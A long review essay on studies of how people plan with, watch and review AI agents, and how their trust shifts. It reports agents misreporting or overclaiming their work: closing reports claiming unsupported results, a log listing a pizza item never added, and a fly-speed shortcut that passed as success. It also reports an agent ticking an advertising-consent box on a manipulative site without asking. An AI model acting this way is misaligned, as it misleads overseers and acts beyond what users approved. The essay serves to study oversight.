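Seven participants edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Ten changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes. One complained that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". An agent that doesn't follow plans faithfully can waste the user's corrections as well as the original plan.

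People took over the browser when the agent was slow or wrong, and sometimes because they wanted to make a choice themselves. The agent had picked a Monday price for one participant who had asked for a weekend. It had also assumed that another participant did not live in Washington state. The aquarium's prices depended on where the participant lived, which only the participant could have known.

Participants generally wanted to approve payments, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting an action. The group rated the system 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five agreed they would like to use it often.

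### Repairing faulty plans with AMBIPOM

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* gave people plans with known errors, which neither Cocoa's study nor Magentic-UI's did. It used AMBIPOM, a system that draws the plan as a diagram of linked steps. Each step goes to one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense.

Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory used AMBIPOM to correct plans for answering questions such as how many chapters a *Harry Potter* book has on average. Each person did four tasks with a basic version and four with a full version. In the basic version, they could edit the plan's steps and links by hand, or write a message about the whole plan and have an LLM rewrite the plan.

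The full version added two kinds of tool. With targeted feedback, users selected part of the plan and asked the LLM to rewrite only that part. With structural edits, they merged several steps into one or split one into several, either by hand or with the LLM's help. The researchers expected these tools to lead to better plans, but they didn't:

| Average result | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
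| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per task | 8.16 minutes | 8.26 minutes |
| Edits and messages | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The two versions differed by four correct answers out of 52 tasks each, and the researchers report no significance tests, so the experiment is weak evidence that the extra tools did harm. It does suggest that they produced no large benefit, although people made about 50% more edits.

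Participants combined the tools freely, so these figures don't measure how well each one worked alone. In the basic version, participants rated editing by hand as matching their intentions better than sending a message about the whole plan (6.4 against 5.6 out of 7), but as taking slightly more mental effort (4.4 against 4.0). One participant compared having the LLM rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice". Nobody chose editing by hand as their favourite method, yet people often returned to it to fix details after the LLM had made a larger change.

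People most often changed a plan's structure by merging and splitting with the LLM's help. Tasks in which they did this tended to end with better plans and more correct answers than tasks in which they used targeted feedback. This is only a correlation, since people chose their tools to suit the problem.

A second test, without human users, helps explain why targeted feedback was difficult. The researchers took correct plans, damaged each in a known way, and gave an LLM a message describing the repair. When a plan for a mathematics problem was missing a step, 86.0% of the repaired plans gave the right answer if the LLM rewrote the whole plan, but only 12.8% did if it saw just the selected part. When a step had a faulty description, the figures were 86.0% and 90.0%, respectively.

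Adding a missing step affects the steps around it, so an LLM that can't see those steps may add it in a way that doesn't fit. The plan can then be broken even if the user identified and described the problem correctly.

### What people change and what they overlook

The available studies record what people changed much better than what they overlooked. The table includes results from earlier experiments where these help with the comparison:

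| Type of edit | What people did | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a missing step | Feng and colleagues counted 12 added steps, and most AMBIPOM plans ended up complete | Park and colleagues found that people often overlook missing steps in written reasoning |
| Splitting a step | AMBIPOM users liked doing this with the LLM's help | Few people who could edit the currency plan got it to work |
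| Changing the order | AMBIPOM users could redraw the links between steps | No study reports how many ordering errors people repaired |
| Changing who does a step | Cocoa users reassigned 15 of 86 steps | Many were trying out the agent, so these were not necessarily corrections |
| Deleting a step | Deletion was rare in Cocoa but common in the 2025 experiment | Most plans in the 2025 experiment needed no deletion |
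| Correcting a fact or value | Some Magentic-UI users spotted a wrong price or assumption during the work | One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway |

The AMBIPOM study assigned different types of error to the plans at random, so it could have filled several of these gaps, but it doesn't report how often people repaired each type.

The study gave each plan one point for each of three essential steps. In the basic version, the average score of 2.90 means that at most five of the 52 final plans lacked a step, yet 15 of the 52 answers were wrong. In the full version, at most ten plans were incomplete and 19 answers were wrong. So at least ten wrong answers in the basic version and nine in the full version must have come from something other than a missing step, such as a wrong fact, a wrong value or a mistake by one of the agents.

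This fits the idea that people are better at fixing a plan's outline, which they see from the start, than its details, which may appear only when the agent acts. That idea still needs a direct test. People also made some good plans worse in the 2025 experiment.

Newer models may leave users with fewer errors to repair, but not necessarily easier ones. AMBIPOM compared three models' plans for the same 200 questions and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini wrote 5. The faults were mostly broken links between steps and mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic was usually sound. A user who reads only the description of each step could easily miss these faults.

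### Seeing the plan, changing it, or telling the agent more

Co-planning could improve a result in at least three ways. Seeing the plan might help users follow the work and step in at the right time. Changing the plan might remove mistakes. The plan might also prompt users to mention something the agent didn't know, in which case a good question could work equally well.

A study of spreadsheet tasks suggests that much of the correction happens through the agent's questions. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to do one task with a planning mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. In the planning mode, the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps.

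Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly. But participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. In the planning mode, about 44% of their requests came in those answers, and only about 8% came after they had seen the plan. Without the planning mode, 41% of their requests came after the agent had changed the spreadsheet.

With the planning mode, people therefore gave the agent information earlier and spent fewer rounds revising the finished work (1.4 compared with 2.2), but tasks took longer (10.4 minutes each compared with 8.8). The spreadsheets had similar contents either way, and almost everyone was satisfied with both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have asked about things that people would have mentioned later anyway, or that it would have included without being told.

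Most participants preferred the planning mode, and 14 praised the ability to edit the plan, although few used it. Kumar and colleagues argue that a sense of control is valuable in itself. This is reasonable as a claim about how pleasant a tool is to use, but they compared only the spreadsheets' contents and did not count the mistakes in them.

The planning mode combined questions, a visible plan and editing, so the study can't separate their effects. Cocoa's comparison with chat has the same problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested versions with some features removed, such as an editable plan that people could not run step by step.

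The 2025 experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of changing a plan, and it found no benefit on average. But the researchers supplied the requests, so participants had few preferences or facts of their own to add. Editing might be more useful when people plan their own errands.

A better experiment would control what the user knows. Participants could receive facts that matter to the task, such as that Maria prefers a phone call or that another meeting ends at 15:00 on Thursday. In half the tasks, the agent would have the same facts. One group would see no plan, a second would see a plan they couldn't edit, and a third would see a plan they could edit. A fourth would answer the agent's questions without seeing a plan. All four would need the same chance to interrupt the agent later, since otherwise people who could only read the plan would have no way to use what they learned from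 it.

If editing the plan helped only when the agent lacked facts, the benefit would come mainly from the user's knowledge. If answering the agent's questions helped just as much in those tasks, the agent could get that knowledge without an editable plan. If editing also helped when the agent already had the facts, users would be fixing the planning itself. Planting equal numbers of missing steps, ordering errors, wrong assignments and wrong values in the plans would show which kinds of error users fix.

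The researchers could also run each original plan and its edited version many times without the user. Any consistent difference in success would then come from the edits, not from luck or the user's help during the work.

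## What users notice while the agent works and when they review it

Users can find the agent's mistakes by watching it work or by checking afterwards what it did. Both depend on the trace, which is the record of plan steps, actions, explanations and screenshots that the agent shows them. For the dentist request, the trace might include a screenshot of the practice's free times and a note that the agent chose 14:30.

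Users who watch the agent work have a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm, but only if they are paying attention when it happens. They can review the work later, when they have time, although the agent will already have acted by then, for example by sending a message.

### An assistant that announces its steps

Live progress reports can make an agent seem faster and more trustworthy. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested these reports with a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. All 45 participants came from one car company, and each made eight requests. One request was for a route to a man who had emailed them his address, with a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10%.

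For four of the requests, the assistant gave a spoken and written update about every five seconds. For example, it announced that it had found the man in the contacts, then his address in an email, and then that it was checking the battery. For the other four, it displayed a message that it was planning and stayed silent until it gave one long answer near the end. The tasks took the same time in both versions, either 26 or 45 seconds.

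The table shows how people's ratings changed when the assistant gave updates. The changes are the midpoints of the intervals that Kirmayr and colleagues report:

| Rating | Scale | Change with updates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1 to 7 | +1.2 | 0.90 to 1.54 |
| Trust | 1 to 7 | +0.3 | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| Detecting and handling risks | −3 to 3 | +0.7 | 0.35 to 1.10 |
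| Workload | 0 to 100 | −4.4 | −8.54 to −0.35 |

The assistant seemed much faster when it gave updates, although it took exactly as long. Workload fell slightly, mainly because people felt less frustrated, although the researchers had expected the updates to increase it by demanding attention more often. Mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly. One participant said the information was the same either way, "but a complete dump is harder to absorb".

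The gain in trust was small, and its interval almost includes zero. It was larger among people who knew LLMs well.

Participants made half their requests while clicking a mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane. Their ratings did not differ consistently between driving and sitting still. But driving performance was not one of the outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether the updates distracted people from the road.

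### Whether the added trust was deserved

The experiment also can't show whether people were right to trust the assistant more. The assistant followed a script with fixed answers, and the researchers told participants that the study was about feedback, not about how well the AI performed. The researchers planted no mistakes, so participants had no wrong results to distrust.

The silent version's final answer also contained much the same information as the updates, including where the address came from and how long the detour would take. So the updates gave people little extra evidence that the assistant was reliable. People even rated the assistant as better at detecting and handling risks when it gave updates, though it did the same things in both versions.

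Hearing the information earlier could still be useful. A user who hears that the assistant has found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts can object before the navigation starts if they meant a different Bergheim. To test this, researchers could make the assistant pick the wrong contact in some tasks and compare how often people object in each version. They would also need to count how often people interrupt when the assistant has picked the right contact.

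In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They still wanted it to check with them about unclear or risky requests, such as those involving emails, but many were happy for it to choose a fast-food stop on its own. These preferences are sensible, but if updates themselves raise trust, people may turn them off before they have good evidence that the assistant is reliable.

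*Morae* (2025) found a similar gain in how well informed people felt. Its agent gave spoken feedback at each step and confirmed when a task was complete. People rated their awareness of the results at 6.40 on average, compared with 4.60 for OpenAI's Operator and 2.60 for another agent, TaxyAI. These self-ratings don't show whether people knew what the agent had done.

*Morae* also notes that people needed more trust to use Operator because its actions were harder to verify. Good feedback may therefore reduce how much trust users need, which could matter more than whether it raises their trust.

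### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Live supervision is harder when the website is misleading. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 kinds of "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Examples include pre-ticked boxes, hidden information and trick questions.

In one case, an agent running on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question made consent to personalised advertising look like a requirement, so the agent ticked the box without asking the user. A progress report saying that the agent had filled in the subscription form would have been true, but it would have given the user no reason to object.

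Tang and colleagues first tested six agents, then compared the best one with people working alone and with people supervising it. Supervisors could watch the agent, override its actions and let it continue. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the manipulation, but not all of it. The researchers attribute this partly to attentional tunnelling, in which people focus so narrowly on one thing that they miss others. Supervision also increased mental effort, and the interface gave people limited control.

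A written plan or running commentary could add to this problem, because users have to divide their attention between the text and the live page. They may read that the agent is about to submit a form without looking at the form, or watch the form and miss a line showing that the agent has misunderstood it.

People who supervise an agent also have habits. When working alone, people often fell for dark patterns because they took mental shortcuts or complied out of habit. Someone who always clicks "accept" on a cookie notice may not object when an agent does the same.

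The agents sometimes mentioned the manipulation explicitly in their written reasoning, but they tended to put finishing the task first. An interface could detect these mentions and pause for the user, which would take less attention than watching everything. This would not help when the agent fails to recognise the manipulation, as often happened. The agents in this study are now old, and newer ones may recognise manipulation more often.

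In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. A strategy might therefore reduce total harm without making users better at stopping the bad actions they see. Researchers should report separately how often users face such actions and how often they stop them.

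### Why people check afterwards

Watching an agent constantly takes away much of the benefit of delegating to it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who cite these interviews in *From Review to Reuse*, report that developers monitored little in real time and reviewed more afterwards.

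*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examines how well such reviews work. It reports three studies of 12 people each. All participants were employees of a large technology company and were familiar with agents, and eight took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first, participants did the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks from the Magentic-UI study. Eight of the 12 wanted to do other things while the agent worked and come back to it later. But nine found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. One said that "you sometimes disassociate yourself" while such tools work.

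People missed small errors that spoiled the result. The final outcome was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, all three items were in the basket, and the participant read this and believed it. The basket actually contained only two, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

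Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some went back to the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. This saves time and can catch an absurd price, but it misses wrong prices that seem plausible. It also misses what *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) calls silent failures in coding, which give users no sign that they need to check.

However, people sometimes notice a flaw and choose to accept it. One participant saw that the agent had returned only five of the six relevant recipes and decided that five were "probably good enough". A researcher who scored only the final list would have wrongly concluded that the participant had missed the omission.

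### Three ways to summarise a finished task

If the trace is too long, a summary might make errors easier to find. The second study compared three kinds. The dentist request shows how they differ:

- A flowchart shows the agent's main actions in order, such as finding the appointment, checking free times, moving the appointment and messaging Maria.
- A text with citations describes the result and how the agent reached it. Clicking on an underlined phrase, such as "Thursday at 14:30", opens the screenshot that supports it.
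- A specification lists what must be true for the result to be correct, such as that the appointment is on a Thursday afternoon, and ticks each requirement that the agent met. It also lists assumptions, such as that "Thursday" means this week's Thursday.

Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and had come back to find it finished. They then judged whether its answer was correct, and could also reply that they had too little information. The researchers made the summaries by hand from real runs of Magentic-UI, and the full trace was always available. Each kind of summary came with three tasks, of which the agent had got two wrong:

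| Summary | Wrong results caught | Correct results recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

For some tasks, the researchers accepted "too little information" as a correct answer. They chose these tasks after the study had begun but before they analysed the results.

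The percentages suggest that requirements and assumptions helped most, but the evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 wrong results caught out of 23, so the best and worst summaries differ by only six judgements. The tasks also differed between summaries, so the errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find.

People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the requirements than with either other summary. They consulted the full trace eight times with the requirements, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They may therefore have caught some of the errors because of the extra reading. One participant found the list of requirements "more confusing" and mainly checked the full trace.

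Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." People judged plans in a similar way in the plan-then-execute experiment. A sensible sequence of steps persuaded them, but the agent had made an error in carrying out one of them.

A flowchart may make this worse because it shows the sequence and leaves out the details. But knowing the process helped people find errors. One participant saw from the steps that the agent had never read the reviews to check whether their writers had children, as the task required. People who saw only requirements or citations sometimes felt lost because they couldn't tell how the agent had reached its answer.

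Some people also took the presence of a screenshot for each part of an answer as proof, without looking at every screenshot or noticing what was missing. People liked summaries that showed what the agent had failed to find, which the flowchart and the citations did not show.

### A checklist that made people more confident

For the third study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Clicking a requirement took users to the relevant text and screenshot, so they could start with the overview and look at details only where they needed to.

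Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the results in each set were wrong. The comparison was fairer than the second study's because the researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface. They also used a newer model, GPT-5, and required participants to answer yes or no.

The table gives the averages and the effect sizes. Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large:

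| Measure | Ordinary trace | With the checklist | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
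| Confidence when they accepted a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the checklist, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no real difference. The interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

The small gain in accuracy with the checklist amounts to two judgements out of 48. People wrongly rejected two correct results with the ordinary trace and none with the checklist. The reported averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong results, 13 of 24, with each interface.

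The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a result were less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05), so checking again when they had doubts might have helped them catch more errors. With the checklist, people were about as confident in the wrong results they accepted (4.82) as in the right ones (4.71).

This finding is also uncertain because it is based on comparing 11 missed errors with 11 others, and the interval only just excludes zero. The calculation treats the judgements as independent, but some people may have made several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

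The researchers suggest that the green ticks may explain part of the extra confidence. The checklist ticked a requirement when the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was wrong. A user could easily mistake this for an independent check. In the pizza order, such a checklist would have ticked all three items because the log listed them.

A tick would be better evidence if it came from the basket or, for the dentist appointment, from the practice's booking system. No participant used a checklist of that kind, so its effect on their judgement is unknown.

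People also tended to check the parts that were easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants checked parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, but people often missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent's search was not thorough.

The study may have missed a benefit of the checklist because participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. In everyday use, people would seldom do that for a minor task. Several participants said they would want a check that took much less effort.

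### Full detail or a summary

These results show why it is hard to choose how much detail a trace should include. Suppose the agent moves the dentist appointment to 19 November instead of 12 November. The full trace contains the wrong date, but it may be one line among dozens of clicks, screenshots and explanations. A summary might give the new time only as Thursday afternoon, which is true of both dates.

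Shortening the trace can remove the detail that would reveal the error. The summarized steps look correct because they describe what the agent meant to do, not how it did it. Adding more steps doesn't help if none of them includes the date.

In the second study, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least of the four options, giving it an average rank of 3.00, where 1 is best. But when eight of them ranked the options by how well they supported checking, the full trace came first, with an average of 2.00. People may say they value detail that they would not read.

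An agent's closing report contains even less detail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave an LLM only the reports of coding agents and asked it to list the types of action each agent had taken. Its lists matched the logs poorly, with an average score of 0.20 out of 1. The score was about the same whether or not the agent had followed its plan, so a sparse report doesn't indicate that something went wrong. The test used an LLM as the reader and looked only at types of action, so it doesn't measure what a developer would understand.

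Some reports also included results that the log didn't support, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each reported result to the action that verified it and marking any without one. A user could then check a few marked results instead of the whole log.

Showing the agent's assumptions also highlights important details. If the agent wrongly took "Thursday" to mean 19 November and the summary includes that assumption, the user can see the mistake without reading the trace. Participants in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. But an agent can list only the assumptions it identifies as such. Two participants in the third study suspected that something was missing when the list was short or empty.

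### A diagram of what the agent did

The flowchart did worst in the second study, but a diagram can still be better than no diagram. Wu and colleagues built Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a finished run into a diagram of the agent's actions, the files and data it used, and how they depend on each other. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that contained errors, some from the user's instructions and others from the agent.

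People understood the agent's work better and found more errors with the diagram than when they had only the prompt. The diagram encouraged them to examine how the agent had done the task as well as what it had produced. This mattered because some errors were hard or impossible to see in the final output.

The two studies of diagrams don't contradict each other. Wu and colleagues compared a diagram with no diagram, while *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared a flowchart with other summaries, each shown alongside the full trace. Their diagrams and tasks also differed. A diagram may help people who would otherwise look only at the result, but still be less useful than a list of requirements.

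Participants in Wu and colleagues' study also had the agent do a related task by adapting either the diagram or the earlier prompt. The two methods did not differ significantly in success, time or difficulty.

The diagram alone was not enough, and people succeeded in checking the work mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Comparing sources may have helped them, or more careful people may have been more likely to compare. But comparison can be necessary, as in the pizza order, where the log did not match the basket and only someone who looked at both could have known that an item was missing.

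## How trust changes after errors and with experience

An error can lower people's trust only if they learn about it. Suppose an agent tries to move a user's dentist appointment to 12 November. If the booking system refuses the request, the user immediately sees an error message. But if the agent books 19 November instead and the user only skims the confirmation, they may trust the agent more than before, because the task seems to have gone well. The user discovers the mistake only when they arrive at the practice on 12 November.

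People can count an error as a success until they discover it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a case from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

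The same laboratory worried about an even less visible error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, so a user who sees only the graph has no reason to trust the agent less.

### Older experiments on visible errors

Before LLM agents, researchers mostly studied trust after errors that people could see. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do on their course. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

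In 2018, the same researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. He et al. used this work to argue for plans that users can edit.

In a 2021 study by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues, 201 people searched for houses in three sessions over a week, with help from an assistant whose advice was sometimes inaccurate. Trust developed slowly and depended heavily on first impressions, but it could recover when the advice improved.

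Experiments with LLM agents have tested only parts of these findings. In the plan-then-execute and robot experiments, people who could change a plan did not trust it significantly more. Neither experiment let people choose between using the agent and working without it, the choice Dietvorst and his colleagues studied. So it is still unclear whether editable plans make people more willing to use an agent that has made mistakes.

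The evidence on first impressions is also indirect. According to *Assistant or Actor?*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju found in controlled simulations that people carry their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system from one task to the next and revise them cautiously.

### A coding agent with silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* tested what people do when an agent's errors are silent. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, silently wrong once and visibly wrong once, and the order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

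Participants had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could move on. The silently wrong code passed these checks, while the visibly wrong code failed them and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them did not guarantee that the code was right.

In one task, the function had to calculate a gym member's balance from charges and refunds. The silently wrong code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, but someone who only reran the supplied example could easily have missed the error.

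Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that made a timetable function merge back-to-back classes into one. Because the rate depended heavily on the task, a different set of tasks could have given a very different overall rate.

The experiment can't show how much a warning helps people find an error, because participants could not continue until the checks passed, which made the visible errors almost impossible to miss.

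### Checking without finding the error

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they do to check it, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find the error and fix it.

The researchers traced how far people got with each silent error:

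| What the participant did | Number of silent errors |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required checks, so a log of their activity would have shown behavioural oversight in almost every case. Many of these checks could not have found the error. Some people asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Others copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle unusual cases, or had it write the tests.

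People were also confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent error in place, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for errors they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough in the task they got right. However, finding an error may itself make people feel they were thorough.

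Smart glasses tracked participants' eye movements, and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither gave a reliable sign that someone was about to miss an error. Overall, people's eyes settled on new points less often in tasks where they fixed the error (147 times a minute) than in tasks where they missed it (167), but the difference was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one error and missed the other. The heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between fixed and missed errors.

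Time was a better indicator. People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although the repair itself must explain some of the difference. When they fixed the error, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An assistant that treated pauses in typing as inattention would often be wrong.

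### Whether people checked better afterwards

Between the rounds, participants learned from the results that they had approved some errors. They fixed 18 of 35 silent errors (51%) in the second round, up from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first.

Participants did something beyond the required checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but their checks seem to have improved. The share of cases with a check relevant to the task rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which people recognised the error rose from 31% to 54%. The improvements in recognising and fixing errors were significant after accounting for differences between the tasks, but the improvement in the relevance of checks was not.

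One participant expected to pass all three tasks but failed one. This made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly. Other participants may have improved because they had more practice. Everyone saw their results, so the study has no comparison group that could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. People who suspect a trap in an experiment may also respond differently from people who find an old mistake in their own work.

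Average confidence in tasks with a silent error barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Confidence ratings alone would have suggested that the feedback had no effect. But people fixed more of the errors in the second round, so their confidence was at least slightly better justified.

The researchers also expected a visible failure to make people check the next piece of code more carefully. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent errors before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%). But the timing seemed to matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

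The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that one success can undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

People fixed 15 of the remaining 36 silent errors (42%), only slightly below their success rate straight after a failure. If extra care had simply worn off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 42%, not to 9%. The low figure may therefore have more to do with those six people than with how long caution lasts.

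Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (ρ = 0.34, p = 0.041), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more errors in this study.

### When people object to a correct action

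An agent can also lose trust without making a mistake. For *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can work with files and send messages. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| Task, in the order students did them | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
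|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students commented on this, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, which means the user thinks the agent did the work well enough but wishes it had asked before acting.

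The evidence for regret is weaker than the evidence that students wanted a preview. The researchers inferred regret from comments instead of asking about it directly, and they had asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they disliked what it wrote.

The agent also may not have exceeded its authority, because the task was to send an email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still wanted a person to review the text first. The student might have objected even after approving a plan, because the step "Send the professor an email" would not have shown the wording.

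The researchers argue that students were cautious because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not because the stakes were high. They point out that students had little wish to approve the agent's actions in the assignment task, even though a mistake could have lost them marks. But in that task the agent only had to say which file was ready, and students could check its answer before submitting anything. For a fair comparison, the agent would have to submit the assignment. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks differed in several ways.

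Trust returned to 3.95 in the next task. This could be a quick recovery, but every student did the tasks in the same order, and the next task required only a recommendation. They might have trusted the agent just as much with that task if it had never sent the email. In the experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues, by contrast, people saw an algorithm err and then decided whether to use it for the same kind of forecast. Asking the students to send a second email with the same agent would test recovery better.

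### Approvals and interruptions in daily use

People who use agents every day often give up the approval step that these students wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

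Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

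The rise in interruptions may not mean that people supervise more closely, because some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. A user who approves every action can object by rejecting a request, but a user who has turned the requests off has to interrupt. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In a classification by Anthropic's model Claude, about 32% gave the agent missing technical information or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

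Anthropic's figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so the most experienced users, with 750 sessions, had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been unusually willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to show that experience changes their trust.

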